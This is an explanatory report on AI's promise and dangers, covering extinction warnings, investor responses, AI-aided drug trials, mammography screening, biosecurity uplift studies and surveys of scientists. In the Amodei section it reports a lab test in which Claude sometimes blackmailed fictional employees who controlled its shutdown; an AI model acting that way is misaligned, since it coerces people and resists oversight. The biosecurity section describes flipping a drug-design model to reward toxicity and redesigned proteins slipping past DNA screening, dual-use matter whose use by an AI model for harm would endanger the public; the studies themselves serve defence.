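# The promise and the dangers of AI in medicine, science and economic growth, and how investors and the public respond to warnings

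## How promises and warnings about AI came to be made together

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that otherwise need human thought. Since the early 2020s, its best-known products have been large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, reason, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that build them expect the technology to cure diseases, speed up science and make economies grow faster. Several leaders of those companies also say it could kill everyone. Makers of a new product rarely warn that it could cause human extinction, and it is not obvious how investors or voters should interpret such a warning.

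Writers on AI use the terms "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" loosely, so this section defines them first. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems such as power or food supply. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A pandemic engineered with AI's help that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential. The difference matters a good deal to investors because there would still be people who own assets after a catastrophe.

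P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe. The term began as half-joking shorthand among people who argued about AI online, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Estimates vary widely. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has given less than 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives more than 95%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. Two people who both say 10% may still disagree, because one means within the next decade and the other means at any time, or because one counts only extinction.

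Transformative AI means AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, so the term covers both good and bad outcomes. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A risk message is any public statement that AI may cause serious harm, whoever makes it.

### The 2015 letter and the 2023 statement

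The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (January 2015) is an early text that joined the promise of AI to a warning. The institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, circulated the letter among people attending its conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories wrote that "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable". Their warning was mild, consisting only of the phrase "potential pitfalls" and a demand that AI systems do what people want them to do. The fear that humans might lose control of superintelligent machines appears in a longer research agenda that accompanied the letter.

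The letter was deliberately mild. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated it, wanted wording acceptable both to researchers who saw advanced AI as an existential risk and to those who thought one-sided press coverage was giving their field a bad name. Both groups accepted the wording. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported over 70 signatures on 11 January in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), including all three founders of DeepMind. Elon Musk signed, and the list came to include Jen-Hsun Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The signatories were asking for more research rather than less AI.

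By 2023 the warning was being made without the promise. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and sets that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe dangers, and that they wanted to show experts how many others shared that concern.

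The sentence made news because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but the leaders of Meta, LeCun's employer, did not. Promise and warning therefore still came from the same people, since the heads of three frontier labs signed a warning about the technology they were building and continued to build it. The sentence gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. Investors could learn from it who was worried, but not what any of the signatories would do next.

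### Amodei's two essays

Amodei has since written at length about both the promise and the dangers of AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what might go right. It starts from what he calls "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He guesses that such AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival.

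Amodei thinks more than half of biology's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years after they first became possible, which suggests to him that a shortage of talent limits progress and that AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because processes in cells and animals run at a fixed speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He is less worried about clinical trials than one might expect, because he thinks much of their length goes into measuring the effects of drugs that barely work, and regulators approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months.

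If he is right, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness, and people might live to about 150. He says he did not use a rigorous method to arrive at this list. He is less confident about economies, where corruption and human habit hinder progress. He calls annual growth of 20% in developing countries a "dream scenario" and says it will not happen by default.

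Amodei also explained in the essay why he talks mostly about danger despite these hopes. He argued that market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas the size of the risks depends on what people do about them, so working on the risks makes more difference. He also thought that praise for AI from an AI company can come across as propaganda, an accusation critics also make about the warnings.

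On 26 January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned to what might go wrong. For the writers of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) it was a sequel, and it keeps the first essay's definition of powerful AI. Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million such geniuses appears around 2027, and to think about it as a national security adviser would. He lists five worries:

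1. The AI systems might have hostile goals of their own.
2. Terrorists or lone attackers might use them to cause mass destruction.
3. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
4. Even a peaceful "country" might put masses of people out of work and concentrate wealth to an extreme degree.
5. The pace of change might do damage that nobody has foreseen.

Within the second group, he fears biological weapons most. Few of the people who could release a plague today want to, since the skill takes years of disciplined study and those who have it have a lot to lose. An AI that coached an angry amateur through every step would give the skill to someone who wants to use it. He rejects the claim that training must produce machines that seek power, but he considers hostile goals a real danger and cites a laboratory test in which Anthropic's own model, Claude, sometimes blackmailed fictional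 employees who controlled its shutdown.

The remedies Amodei proposes are modest compared with the dangers he describes. He wants laws requiring frontier labs to disclose their tests and the problems they find, and controls on chip exports that would give democracies a few years' lead over authoritarian states. He calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and governments would carry on. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the piece worth reading more for these remedies than for its warnings. Amodei still expects humanity to get the world described in his first essay if it passes the test.

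### What a warning could do to investment

Meanwhile, investors have been paying for the promise in advance. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips) of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to company forecasts collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Some of Amazon's spending is not for AI. Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google in the third quarter.

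Someone with money to invest could respond to a risk message in at least five ways.

The simplest possibility is that a warning about AI frightens investors off. A share is worth what a buyer expects it to pay in future, so a new danger lowers its value. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, and its payments will then grow by 4% a year. A buyer who wants an 8% return will pay $25 for it, which is $1 divided by the difference between 0.08 and 0.04. If the buyer comes to believe there is a 1% chance each year that a disaster wipes the company out, the price drops by about a fifth, to about $20. If warnings work this way, shares in AI companies should fall relative to the rest of the market after a serious warning and stay down. Frontier labs should find it harder to raise money, and the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres, should scale back their plans.

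A warning could also work as an advertisement. Only a very capable system could threaten humanity, so an investor who dismisses the danger may still take note of the capability. If so, prices and valuations should rise after a warning, most of all for the company that gave it. Amodei says people told him that speaking up for AI regulation and export controls could bring Anthropic unfavourable treatment, yet the company's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. The rise seems to fit the advertising explanation but is weak evidence for it. Anthropic was arguing about policy, not announcing that its product might kill people, and Axios reported that by the end of that year American executives were talking about its coding tools, which could also explain the rise. A better test would compare Anthropic with rivals that kept quiet over the same months.

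Investors may also have good reason to do nothing, because no investment can insure them against extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could sell every AI share and buy farmland, but the farmland would be as useless as the shares after extinction, and the seller could miss large gains if humanity survived. The calculation with the $25 share no longer works, since the yearly 1% risk now also applies to whatever the buyer would have bought instead. Long-term interest rates might still move, because people who doubt that they have a future have less reason to save for it. On this view, share prices should stay flat after a warning even if many shareholders privately hold a high P(doom). But prices could also stay flat because nobody believed the warning, because everybody knew it already, or because frightened sellers and impressed buyers cancelled each other out. In the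 last case, trading should be unusually heavy.

A warning can matter even to investors who don't believe it, if they expect somebody to act on it. If politicians respond with rules, or the labs hold back, less money goes into chips and data centres. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' capital expenditure will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". This effect depends far more on who gives the warning and what they propose than on how frightening it is. The 2023 statement proposed nothing specific and Amodei's second essay argues against a halt, so neither should have affected investors much in this way. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 are a better test.

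Share prices should also move in a different pattern across companies than they would if investors were simply frightened. Chip makers and data-centre builders depend on other firms' capital spending, so their shares should fall most. The hyperscalers' shares might even rise for a while, because construction has used up much of their cash. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion in the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

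Finally, fear can create customers. People who take a warning seriously may want to pay for protection, such as computer security, defences against engineered viruses or research on controlling AI. Within days of the 2015 letter, on 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants to carry out the letter's programme, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. This is a weak example because the money was a gift with no return in view, and Musk had signed the letter himself, so it is very unlikely to have been what persuaded him. Amodei mentions a proposal that is closer to a market, in which a government would promise in advance to pay a set price for respirators and other equipment in a biological attack, so that suppliers stockpile them now.

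If demand for protection is strong, money should move towards companies that make defences after a warning, and total investment in AI need not fall. A frontier lab with a reputation for caution could also gain. From the outside, that gain would look much like the result of advertising, and telling whether it was would require evidence on why customers and investors chose that lab.

These effects are hard to separate from those of other news. A 1% move in the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, caused by a warning would have been undetectable on 29 October 2026, when the shares lost almost 13%, or $500 billion, in their worst trading day ever. Amazon fell roughly 7% that evening, and Microsoft had risen about 4% the evening before. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes these moves to sales, profits and the cost of data centres.

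## Medicine: clinical trials of benefit and tests of biological misuse

Amodei hopes AI will let doctors prevent or treat nearly all disease, but fears it will help an amateur release a plague. Researchers have tested parts of both claims with randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a drug or an AI model and who does not. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their results is probably due to the drug or the model.

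### Why most new drugs fail

Drug development usually starts with a target, a protein in the body that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. The most promising candidate then goes through three phases of trials in people. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy ones, to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to about a hundred patients, sometimes several hundred, to get a first idea of whether it works. A small, early phase 2 trial is called phase 2a. In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and regulators normally base their approval on the results.

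The trade group Biotechnology Innovation Organization followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 in its report *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021). About 52% got through phase 1, 29% of those got through phase 2, and 58% of those got through phase 3. Regulators approved 91% of the drugs whose makers then applied for approval. Together, these rates give a drug entering phase 1 a 7.9% chance of approval.

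Phase 2 is the hardest phase because it is often the first test of whether a drug's target matters in sick people. A molecule can do exactly what its designers intended and still not help, because they were wrong about the disease. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why 90% of clinical drug development fails and how to improve it?*, attribute 40% to 50% of failures to drugs not working well enough and about 30% to side effects. If AI got every drug through phase 1 and changed nothing else, the overall chance of approval would rise from 8% to 15%, compared with 27% if it got every drug through phase 2 instead.

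### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is probably the best-tested drug for which AI supplied both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In this disease, scar tissue slowly fills the lungs, and many patients die within five years of diagnosis. The drug's developers explain in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that one AI program identified the protein TNIK as a likely driver of scarring, and another generated molecules to block it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, these molecules could attach to a particular part of the protein, and the finished drug also has a section that fills a deep pocket there.

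The developers took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimated that the industry takes about four and a half years for comparable steps. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people then found the drug safe enough for further testing.

In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took one of three dose schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, and could stay on their usual medicines. The trial was mainly a check of safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease gets worse. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by 98.4 mL in the group on the highest single daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. A few patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

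A rise is unusual in this disease, so the result is encouraging, but each of those averages comes from fewer than 20 people. The 95% confidence intervals reported in *Nature Medicine* (2025) overlap, running from a rise of 11 mL to a rise of 186 mL in the high-dose group and from a fall of 116 mL to a rise of 76 mL in the placebo group. The high-dose group was also the best of three, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it is. The trial lasted only 12 weeks, which is short for an illness that lasts years.

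Other drugs for the same disease have had promising results at this stage and then failed. Bexotegrast reduced scar tissue and the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week phase 2 trial, but its maker, Pliant, stopped the next, larger trial in 2025 on the advice of its safety monitors. Pamrevlumab did well over 48 weeks in about a hundred patients but failed in phase 3 in 2023. Neither failure had anything to do with AI, but rentosertib's origin in AI is no reason to expect better odds in phase 3 than these drugs had.

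The phase 2a trial also couldn't test whether AI helped find the drug. It randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo, and nobody ran a parallel search for a lung drug without AI. Even after a success in phase 3, we wouldn't know whether chemists working without AI could have found something as good. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that TNIK is a well-understood target with one main shape for a drug to bind to, so the method may work less well on proteins that keep changing shape.

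Insilico Medicine's July press release, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), announced the trial, and on 9 September Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the first patient had received a dose. Phase 3 trials in this disease usually follow each patient for a year, so results are unlikely before 2028. TechSpot's *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* reported that rentosertib seemed to lower patients' biological age, a score that researchers calculate from measurements of the body. A lower score doesn't show that anybody will live longer.

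### How many AI-discovered drugs there are

No regulator keeps an official list of drugs developed with AI, and the count depends on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to qualify. Insilico calls its trial the first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, the kind that proposes new molecules. If that is right, no such drug had entered phase 3 before Insilico's did in September 2026, and regulators would not have approved any by then, since approval normally comes after phase 3.

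Looser definitions give higher numbers. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, came out of a search that combined physical simulation with machine learning, and its owner Takeda reported success in phase 3 in December 2025. Baricitinib was already an approved arthritis drug when the company BenevolentAI used its software to suggest it for COVID-19, which was useful but far from inventing a cure. American regulators approved that use in 2022.

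Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 75 molecules that AI-focused companies and their partners had brought into human trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023. Between 80% and 90% of those that had finished phase 1 passed it, far above the usual rate. About 40% passed phase 2, which is close to the industry's usual rate, but this figure is based on only about ten drugs. These results would fit with AI being good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties, but not yet much better than people at working out what causes disease. The figures predate the newest models, and companies may have started with easier targets.

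### AI in breast-cancer screening

Breast-cancer screening has produced stronger evidence about AI than drug discovery has, because researchers could randomly assign women to screening with or without it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results of the MASAI trial, which enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Half the women had the usual double reading. For the other half, an AI program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

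ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier results from the same trial, radiologists had 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers were found. Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and women diagnosed with them get treatment they don't need. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. If AI catches dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

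There were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a rate 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.41), although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported that AI "achieved a 12% reduction". Gommers and colleagues did establish that AI is not much worse than double reading. They had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the top of the confidence interval, 18%, is just within that limit.

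Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Sensitivity has the same weakness as the count of cancers found, since finding a harmless tumour counts as a success. The best-supported benefit so far is that radiologists can do much less reading without missing noticeably more cancers, which is very useful where radiologists are scarce. The trial can't show whether AI saves lives. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, was more impressed by the 12%, but noted that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

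AI may help more by deciding who needs a better scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial among women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI program rated as high-risk. Those who got an extra MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who did not. Because the AI only selected women for MRI, judging its contribution would mean comparing it with other ways of selecting them, such as by breast density or family history.

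England has since launched a trial with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That is more than six times as many women as in MASAI. If the 12% drop is real and the English researchers compare two equal groups on the same measure, they have a somewhat better than even chance of confirming it.

### Whether ideas or trials set the pace

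These results are far smaller than the promises. Amodei made one such promise, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the American programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease within about a decade. A less burdensome screening programme and a lung drug in phase 3 neither confirm nor refute Hassabis's prediction, because both began with much weaker AI than exists now. The disagreement is about what would slow down a much more capable AI.

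Sceptics think that trials and human biology would limit how much AI can speed up drug development. Paul and colleagues estimate that a drug takes about 13.5 years to get from the start of the search to the market. Cutting the search from four and a half years to 18 months, as Insilico did, would still leave a total of ten and a half years. Insilico announced its candidate in early 2021, and the drug took more than five years to reach phase 3. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: what is realistic, what are illusions?*, calculated that fewer failures in clinical trials would be worth more than a faster or cheaper search. Preventing those failures requires knowing how patients respond to a drug, and much of that knowledge comes only from running the trial.

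Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because the drugs are weak, and there is some mathematics behind this. Suppose a drug changes some measurement by an average amount δ, and the measurement varies between patients with a standard deviation of σ. A trial with the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) needs roughly

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

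patients in each group. A drug whose effect is a fifth of the standard deviation needs 400 patients per group. If the effect is four times as large, 25 are enough. This has happened in practice. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, went from its first patients in 1998 to American approval in 2001, partly because nearly all the early patients improved.

A more effective drug reduces the number of patients a trial needs much more than it reduces the trial's length. Doctors can see within weeks whether an antibiotic works or a tumour shrinks. In a trial of a drug to prevent dementia, they have to wait until enough people on the placebo develop dementia, however good the drug is. A blood test that reliably predicted the disease would shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that changing the test result changes the disease. So AI's promise in medicine seems most plausible for infections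 and many cancers, and least plausible for ageing and slow diseases of the brain. Much also depends on whether AI can choose drug targets well enough to raise the success rate in phase 2 trials, and the record of about ten drugs is too small to tell.

### Why the same models can do harm

A company that designs drugs needs to know which molecules are poisonous, so it trains a model on past toxicity measurements and has its design program discard any molecule the model scores as dangerous. Someone who wants a poison could use the same scores to keep those molecules instead. Programs that design proteins or genetic sequences pose a similar problem, because the calculation that fits a protein to its target is the same whether the protein heals or harms. This is harder to fix than most safety problems because removing the dangerous knowledge would often remove the useful knowledge too.

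In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues, who worked with a small American drug company, examined how their methods could be misused. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked them to consider the question. They changed their drug-design program to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction, and a poisoner would still have to make and deliver one. Known chemical weapons are also already toxic enough to do great harm. The study is now mostly of historical interest, but it persuaded many people in the field that misuse was their problem too.

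Companies that sell made-to-order DNA compare customers' orders with records of dangerous genes, but AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while the protein might still work. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues generated more than 70,000 such variants of 72 proteins of concern, all on a computer, and ran them through four screening programs. The programs missed many of them. The researchers then worked with the suppliers on a fix, after which the programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

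The repair is good news, but about 3% still got through, and screening can only stop orders placed with companies that screen. Nobody in the study made the proteins, so the researchers don't know how many would have worked, and they could not have tested this without making the proteins they were worried about.

Designing whole viruses raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2025, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI to design viruses that attack only bacteria and could one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. In August 2026, Pappas wrote in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that such research was outpacing the rules for it, and Wong and Tee (2026) raised a similar worry in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) add in *How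 AI makes biological research more dangerous* that guardrails are hard to build when nobody knows how some AI systems will behave.

General-purpose language models can also help in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had made a common laboratory method 79 times as efficient. Such an improvement would help scientists, but it might also help someone who intends harm.

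### What uplift studies have found

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word covers both helpful and harmful gains. Researchers can't ethically ask people to build weapons, so they use written exercises or harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills.

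Early written exercises found that AI gave people little help in planning biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two of them. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, which could have been due to chance. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in quality between attack plans made with and without AI. Later models gave more help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares past studies, reports that Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold improvement with its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.

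*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. However, the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten of the novices alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so only part of the study was randomised. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

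The threshold study is much bigger, with 527 teams in three randomised groups. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 67 experts scored the teams' work without knowing who had used AI. Overall, the effect of AI stayed below the threshold the researchers had set, and biology caused the least concern. This does not directly contradict Zhang and colleagues, who counted correct answers to test questions, because someone can answer many more questions correctly and still not produce a much more dangerous plan.

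*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory, run for the non-profit Active Site. It tested hands-on skill, which the evidence above does not measure. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that stand in for skills needed to make a virus. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters in the public versions.

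Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, still reports a positive trend because the AI group did better on most of the smaller measures, including 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group came to see the models as less useful during the trial, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

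Fewer people finished than forecasters had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial was too small for its main purpose, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against an enormous effect of mid-2025 models on complete beginners, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

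Models that beat virologists on written tests did little for beginners in the laboratory. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the participants' chats and notebooks, where the models often gave wrong advice. On one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. On that count, up to 41% of those with a workable plan managed the practical work, rather than 21%.

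This makes the original result less reassuring, because hands-on skill seems to have been a smaller obstacle than it looked and models can improve. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) likewise argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a poor safeguard. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks. Better advice on paper might still not get beginners through the practical work, and finding out would require repeating the trial with current models. It is also unclear how well test scores predict laboratory ability in general. Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia now have a grant to study this, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

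These trials are slow compared with the pace of AI releases. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's authors counted four new frontier models released while it was running. He suggests repeating such trials about every six months, and says this one cost $1.9 million, very little compared with what AI companies spend on chips. He also warns that the trial covers only one route to harm, in which a beginner learns laboratory work from AI. A trained biologist may gain more from AI and may start much closer to being dangerous, but experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to score.

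Drug trials and uplift trials are both too small to detect rare events. If a side effect appeared in none of the 18 patients on one dose of rentosertib, its true rate could still be as high as 15%. If none of the 77 people with AI had finished the tasks, the true share who could do so might still have been nearly 4%. If one novice in a thousand had the patience and talent to do real damage with AI's help, a group of 77 would probably not include such a person. Uplift trials also can't measure how many people want to cause a plague, since all the participants volunteered for harmless work, so they can't give the probability of a biological attack. Trials of today's drugs likewise can't show when AI will have cured most diseases.

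Robots could eventually make the participants' clumsiness irrelevant. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the machines. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals and help when equipment failed. The experiments involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. AutoDNA's builders did not measure how much it would help a novice.

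## Science and growth: what surveys of researchers and economic data show

A clinical trial tests one drug or screening program. It would be very hard to run such a trial on science as a whole, so economists mostly ask scientists how they use AI or look at what scientists publish.

### Time saved and ideas waiting

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science*. They also analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and listed more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. On average, the scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half use AI every day.

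Yet 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, above all testing and checking. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists had noticed such a shift in their own work over the past two years.

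The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and people can't easily know how long the same work would have taken without AI. Google and Google DeepMind, which develop AI, ran the study with MIT FutureTech, a research group. They recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen AI users. Hall also reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, such a person gains at most about five.

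A growing backlog isn't necessarily a bad sign. Suppose a laboratory has 12 ideas a year and can test 10 of them. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests 10, but it can choose them from 24 ideas instead of 12. The gain depends on how well its researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them. Robots could allow more tests, but James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

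*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own users, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. That would help explain why laboratories haven't sped up as much as desk work. In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had signed up for a ChatGPT plan. A 2025 survey cited in *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, covered researchers more broadly. It found that 58% used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Both groups could be right, because the first was predicting speed and the second quality.

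Publications are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify papers whose authors had used AI, and concluded that the tools increase the impact of individual scientists but narrow the range of what science as a whole studies. Some of the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed likewise reported a shift towards safer questions. However, scientists who take up AI early may already have been more successful than their colleagues.

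In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT reported large gains from AI in a materials laboratory, in a study that seemed to measure AI's effect on research directly. After a review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence" in the data or the findings, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

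AI has most clearly sped up research in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

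Counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, made up a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI is not only good at finding counterexamples.

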